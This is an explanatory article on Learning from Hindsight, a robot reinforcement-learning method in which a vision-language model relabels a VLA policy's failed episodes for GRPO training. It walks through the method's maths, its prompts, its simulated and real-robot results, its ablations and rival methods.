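Learning from Hindsight (LfH), which Xu and colleagues released in July 2026, relabels a robot's failures while the robot is still learning. A policy attempts a task, a VLM describes and scores the failed attempts, and the policy trains on the original and relabeled episodes before trying again. The paper exists in two versions, *Learning More from Less* and *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, and a few figures differ between them.

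In the main experiments, the policy was π0.5, a VLA already trained on a few demonstrations of simulated tabletop tasks. The relabeler was Qwen3-VL-235B, a VLM that received video from one camera facing the robot.

### Why eight failures give no gradient

LfH builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models to solve math problems. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and favors actions that lead to more reward than predicted. This network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computing time. GRPO drops the network and replaces its prediction with the average reward from several attempts at the same problem.

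Each attempt $i$ in a group of $K$ gets an advantage $\hat{A}_i$, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. Leaving out an optional penalty for straying too far from a reference policy, training then maximizes

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_t \min\bigl(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\bigr), \qquad r_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t}, g)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t}, g)}.$$

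$\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the episodes, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained. The update makes actions from better-than-average attempts more probable and actions from worse ones less probable. Once an action's probability has changed by a fraction $\epsilon$ in the favored direction, the clip removes the incentive to move it further. When all eight attempts fail, every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero, so the sum is zero and the policy doesn't change.

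This happens more often in robot training than in language model training, partly because the groups are smaller. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, whereas Xu and colleagues used eight episodes per group in simulation and four on a real robot. At a success rate of 10%, every attempt fails in about 0.1% of groups of 64, 43% of groups of eight and 66% of groups of four.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for language models, has a simple remedy. It discards groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. This is slow with a robot, and it would never finish if the policy never succeeded. At a success rate of 1%, only about one group of eight in 13 contains a success, so each useful group takes about 100 episodes, or 50 minutes of robot time at 30 seconds each.

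### One round of training

LfH keeps the failed groups and gives them a second instruction. One round in simulation goes as follows:

1. The policy runs in 64 simulated environments, which gives eight groups of eight episodes. All the episodes in a group have the same commanded instruction, and the simulator gives each a reward of 1 or 0.
2. LfH selects the groups with an average reward below 0.8, meaning those with at most six successes.
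3. From each selected group, it picks one failed episode at random.
4. The VLM watches that episode and writes an instruction based on what the robot touched and moved. If the robot touched nothing, the VLM answers "Nothing" and the group gets no second instruction.
5. The VLM watches all eight episodes and judges whether each one fulfilled the new instruction. "Yes" counts as 1, "no" as 0 and "unsure" as 0.5.
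6. The policy trains on the original groups and the relabeled ones together.

All eight episodes need the same new instruction because GRPO compares them with one another. If each had its own instruction, a clumsy episode with an easy instruction could receive more credit than a good episode with a harder one.

In an invented group of eight attempts, the command was "put the green container in the bowl". All eight failed, and the VLM labeled one of them "put the tape in the bowl".

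| Episodes | What the robot did | Reward for the command | Advantage | Score for the new instruction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Put the tape in the bowl | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1.21 |
| 4 | Lowered the tape behind the rim, out of view | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.13 |
| 5–8 | Dropped the tape on the table | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.94 |

The average score is 3.5/8 = 0.4375 and the standard deviation is about 0.464, so each of the first three episodes has an advantage of (1 − 0.4375)/0.464 = 1.21. Given the instruction "put the tape in the bowl", the policy becomes more likely to move as it did in episodes 1–3 and less likely to move as it did in episodes 5–8. Behavior cloning would have used only episodes 1–3.

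If all eight episodes had ended with the tape in the bowl, all the new scores would be 1 and the group would still have no effect. The same goes for a label like "touch the tape", which is true of all eight. In GRPO, a label only has an effect if it is true of some episodes in the group and false of others.

A score of 0.5 can also give an unclear episode the same advantage as a definite success when every other episode in its group scores 0. Suppose seven episodes score 0 and one scores 0.5. The average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.165, so the unclear episode's advantage is 2.65. A score of 1 would give the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. Leaving "unsure" episodes out of the group would avoid this. Even so, Xu and colleagues found that learning was faster with the "unsure" option than when the VLM had to choose between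 yes and no.

### The two prompts

The relabeling prompt and the scoring prompt consist mostly of rules against particular mistakes. The table paraphrases them.

| Prompt | Rule | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeling | The robot may have failed the command or done something else | Assuming that the command describes the video |
| Relabeling | Here are the objects in the scene | Invented or inconsistent names |
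| Relabeling | Check whether the fingers closed on or pressed an object, and whether the object or its shadow moved | Describing a near miss as a grasp |
| Relabeling | Without contact, answer "Nothing" | Giving idle movement a label |
| Relabeling | Write one command of fewer than 20 words, with "bowl" instead of a name like "akita_black_bowl_1" | Wording that no user would choose |
| Relabeling | Don't copy the original command | Labeling a failure as a success |
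| Scoring | Describe the first and last frames and list the changes before judging | Deciding first and finding reasons afterward |
| Scoring | Don't infer actions that aren't visible | Inventing a plausible story |
| Scoring | "In" a container means inside it, not on top or beside it | Accepting near misses |
| Scoring | An object in the wrong place is a failure, even if the robot moved it | Giving credit for effort |
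| Scoring | The gripper may still be touching the object | Rejecting real successes |
| Scoring | If the final location isn't clear, answer "unsure" | Guessing |

The relabeling prompt includes the original command, which can help the VLM recognize objects but may also influence its description. In one episode, the command was "put the wine bottle in the bowl" and the robot only moved the bottle, but the VLM labeled the episode "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl". The label keeps both objects from the command and changes only the action. The rule against copying may have pushed the VLM toward another verb, but one example isn't enough to establish that. An easy test would be to run the same videos through the prompt with and without the command.

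The contact rule also limits what the robot can learn. If the gripper moves to a point just above a mug, the episode gets no label, although "move above the mug" would be true and might be useful. The scoring prompt also bases success on the last frame, so "lift the tape" would fail if the robot had put the tape back down by then.

### From scores to an update

The relabeled episodes go into the GRPO formula with one change. The new policy's probability is for the hindsight instruction $g'$, while the old policy's is for the command $g$ that it actually received:

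$$\tilde{r}_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t}, g')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t}, g)}.$$

In ordinary GRPO this ratio starts each round at 1, since the two policies are identical before the first update. Here it can start above or below 1. Suppose a movement toward the tape had a probability of 0.5 under the command about the green container. If its probability under "put the tape in the bowl" is 0.3, the ratio is 0.6, and a positive advantage raises the probability with 60% of the usual strength. If its probability under the new command is 0.7, the ratio is 1.4. The real robot used $\epsilon = 0.2$, which sets the upper limit at 1.2, so a positive advantage would have no effect in this case.

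Negative advantages can produce large penalties. The formula takes the smaller of its two terms, so the clip doesn't limit the penalty when the ratio is high. Suppose a movement in episode 5 had a probability of 0.1 under the command and 0.5 under the new instruction. The ratio is 5, and with an advantage of −0.94, this one step contributes 5 × (−0.94) = −4.7.

Xu and colleagues did see very large losses from relabeled groups, especially early in training, which they attribute to noisy scores. They therefore cap the hindsight loss:

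$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda \min(\mathcal{L}_{\text{hindsight}},\, c).$$

They set $c$ near the 85th percentile of the losses early in training and chose $\lambda$ so that the two terms were about equally large. As written, the formula replaces any loss above $c$ with a constant, which has no gradient, so the cap drops the most extreme hindsight updates instead of shrinking them.

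The ratio corrects each step separately, because the product of the ratios over a whole episode is usually too small to learn from. This introduces some bias, since the ratio accounts for how likely the robot was to grasp the tape once its gripper was next to it, but not how likely it was to get there under the new instruction.

### Results on unfamiliar tasks

The main test used tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of the popular simulated benchmark LIBERO. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny shifts in objects' starting positions, so a policy can score above 90% by memorizing movements. When the team replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, a policy told to pick up the salad dressing grasped the soup. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx".

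For the main test, Xu and colleagues used the kind of LIBERO-PRO change that keeps the familiar scene but requires a different object, action or final position. The starting policy rarely succeeded at these tasks. The team then trained it directly on them, so the results show how fast a policy learns an unfamiliar task by practicing it, not how well it does on tasks it has never tried.

Each method trained for 40 steps with the same number of episodes and four random seeds. LfH reached GRPO's final level in five or six steps, while GRPO took nearly 30, so LfH needed about a fifth of the episodes. It kept 70–80% of the groups for training, compared with 20–40% for GRPO.

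A fivefold saving can come from a small difference in success rate. On one set of tasks, LfH led GRPO by only about six points after 20 steps, but GRPO improves so slowly that it needs many training steps to gain a few points. The paper's main charts show relative gain, which is the success rate divided by the initial success rate, minus one. On that scale, going from 2% to 6% counts as twice the gain of going from 20% to 40%.

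LfH also beat GRPO with rewards from RoboMETER, a model that scores how much progress a robot has made toward the commanded task. Xu and colleagues conclude that changing the task can help more than scoring the original task in finer detail. But the comparison is harder to interpret because the version with progress scores also kept only 20–40% of its groups. This is odd, since eight different episodes should rarely make exactly the same amount of progress. If the filter removed groups on the basis of success alone, it discarded the groups where progress scores would have been most useful to GRPO.

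The advantage over GRPO also appeared with two other VLAs, GR00T and OpenVLA-OFT. In a preliminary test, it appeared even when the instructions were familiar and only the objects' positions had changed. This is more surprising because new instruction labels don't obviously help a robot handle moved objects. The relabeled episodes contain grasps at the new positions, which may explain the result.

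On the microwave task, where the starting policy never succeeded, GRPO discarded almost every group and LfH kept nearly 80%. In sample episodes from training step 40, the GRPO policy repeatedly approaches the same mug in much the same way, while the LfH policy handles objects in more varied ways. This difference is better evidence that LfH made its policy more varied than that GRPO made its policy more repetitive. A policy hardly changes when nearly all its groups are discarded, so the GRPO policy was probably about as repetitive at the start. Xu and colleagues instead interpret the episodes as GRPO collapsing into repeated failures.

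### The green container

The team also trained a real Franka arm in a setup with two drawers, a rack and a few objects. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations for each of ten tasks, then had it practice "put the green container into the bowl", a task it had never completed. It often grasped the tape whatever the instruction. The VLM labeled such failures "pick up the tape" or "move the tape to the bowl".

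Each round had 32 episodes of up to 30 seconds. After five rounds, or 160 episodes, the success rate was 56% with LfH and 22% with GRPO. But each method had only one training run, and GRPO can't start learning until the robot succeeds once by chance. Whether that happens in the first round or the third could change its final success rate a lot, so a few more runs of each method would help show how much of the gap is luck.

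A person watched every episode and decided whether the robot had carried out the command. The VLM scored only the hindsight instructions. The method therefore made better use of the robot's time but still needed human supervision.

*Learning More from Less* describes the container task as held out from the demonstrations, yet lists "put the green container in the bowl" first among its demonstration tasks. If the list is correct, the policy had 20 demonstrations of nearly the same instruction and still went for the tape. Relabeling would then have helped mainly by teaching the policy which words go with which object, rather than how to perform a new task. The labels fit this explanation, since training on "move the tape to the bowl" could teach the policy to distinguish requests for the tape from requests for the container. The result would also be a weaker test of whether the policy can learn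 a new task.

### Testing other explanations

LfH changes several things at once. It adds new sentences, new scores and extra updates, and any of these might help without the labels being accurate. The controls change or remove one part at a time:

| Change | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the command and keep the original rewards | More varied wording is enough | Slightly better than GRPO, well below LfH |
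| Keep the command but let the VLM score it | New rewards are enough | Slightly better than GRPO, well below LfH |
| Give random rewards | Any gradient is better than none | Limited gain |
| Train more times on the same episodes | GRPO doesn't use its data enough | No consistent gain, and the best setting stays below LfH |
| Shuffle the hindsight instructions among groups | Labels don't have to match the movements | 0% instead of 94% on the microwave task |
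| Imitate the relabeled episodes | Reinforcement learning isn't needed | 1.5% instead of 29.1% after 20 steps |

Some of these controls are easy for LfH to beat. Paraphrasing can't help a group of eight failures, because the rewards are still all zero. Letting the VLM score the command isn't much better. If the simulator has recorded eight failures, any score above zero must be a mistake or an "unsure", so this control mostly adds errors to the groups that LfH was meant to help.

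Random rewards are a better test because they give failed groups a gradient that carries no information. Shuffling the labels is better still because it breaks only the connection between labels and movements. The fall to 0% shows that this connection was necessary. It doesn't show that false labels did harm, because GRPO without relabeling also stayed at 0% on this task. Measuring harm would require shuffling the labels on a task where GRPO makes some progress without relabeling.

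The paper's main explanation for why LfH works is that relabeling lets GRPO learn from groups without a single success, but relabeling groups with as many as six successes in eight must also have helped, even though GRPO could already learn from them. A threshold of 0.1 relabels only the groups without a success, since one success in eight already gives an average of 0.125. That setting did worse than 0.5, which did worse than 0.8. Relabeling every group, or a random 70% of them, also did worse than using the 0.8 threshold.

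### When the failures are all alike

LfH depends on what the robot does wrong. If it makes the same mistake eight times, one label fits all eight episodes and their scores don't differ. If it only hovers, the VLM should answer "Nothing". In either case the policy learns nothing from the group, however good the relabeler is.

Adding random noise to the robot's actions makes its attempts more varied. Xu and colleagues tried several noise levels, and both GRPO and LfH did best at a moderate one. The policy explored too little when the noise was lower, and its movements became incoherent when the noise was too high. LfH benefited more from the moderate level, which makes sense because GRPO can use variety only when it leads to success at the command.

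Labeling also added about 155 seconds to each training step on eight H100s (expensive data center chips), or about an hour and 45 minutes over 40 steps. Scoring probably takes most of that time, since each selected group needs one description and up to eight judgments. In simulation, the same chips could have run more episodes instead, so saving four fifths of the episodes doesn't save four fifths of the time. On a real Franka arm, a round of 32 episodes takes up to 16 minutes, plus the time to put the objects back, so two or three minutes of labeling would be a modest addition.

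### Rival uses of failed episodes

No other group appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique of LfH by early December 2026. Several groups have published other ways to learn more from failed episodes, but they used different benchmarks, so their results can't be compared directly with LfH's.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, keep the original command and rank the failures by how well the robot moved. The reward for an episode is

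$$R(\tau) = \text{success}(\tau) + 0.2\,q(\tau),$$

where $q$ is a quality score between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, it depends on the greatest force the robot applied to any object that wasn't part of the task. Two failures with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.3 get rewards of 0.18 and 0.06, so they no longer tie, but even the clumsiest success gets at least 1. The method compares each reward with the average of the others in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small difference in quality stays small. The same change might fix LfH's problem with a lone "unsure".

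On four simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, Prism-GRPO matched ordinary GRPO with up to 56% fewer episodes. It also discourages side effects that an outcome-only label leaves out, such as knocking over a vase. But it relies on careful movement and success going together. A robot that stays still fails the task but gets a perfect quality score because it touches nothing. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like standard GRPO, needs a policy that sometimes succeeds. The microwave task shows that LfH doesn't need this, so the two methods could complement each other.

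*When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) uses a VLM to find the point where a failed episode went wrong. Ordinary GRPO penalizes every action in a failed episode equally, while the paper's method, MART-GRPO, penalizes only the actions up to and including the error. If a robot drops a cup in the third second, its later movements do little to explain the failure. MART-GRPO had higher success rates than ordinary GRPO on several tasks. It can't help when every episode in a group fails, because the advantages are already zero.

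Relabeling can also restore the original instruction rather than replace it. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains robots that can carry out single steps but stall partway through longer tasks. While the robot works, a VLM replaces the full instruction with the next step, such as turning on the stove. *CoachSI* then keeps only the successful episodes and relabels them with the original instruction, so the policy learns to do the whole task without the VLM's help. On 18 long tasks in unfamiliar simulated kitchens, success rose from 47.4% to 59.3%. It reached only 51.7% when the training episodes kept the step-by-step instructions.

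These labels are less likely to be wrong than those in LfH because the simulator has confirmed that the robot completed the task. But the approach works only if the robot already has the necessary skills and coaching produces some successes. With coaching, the robot completed 28.7% of the test episodes that the policy had failed by itself, and the rest would supply no training data.

How much relabeling reduces the data an agent needs also depends on what other guidance the agent gets. Using Phi-Nav, the navigation method that describes an agent's whole route, Kim, Kim and Lee needed only 90% of the expert demonstrations to beat the best result of ordinary training. Their agent gets an expert's correction at every step, so it can learn from a wrong turn even without a new label. Relabeling can help much more when a robot learns only from success or failure.
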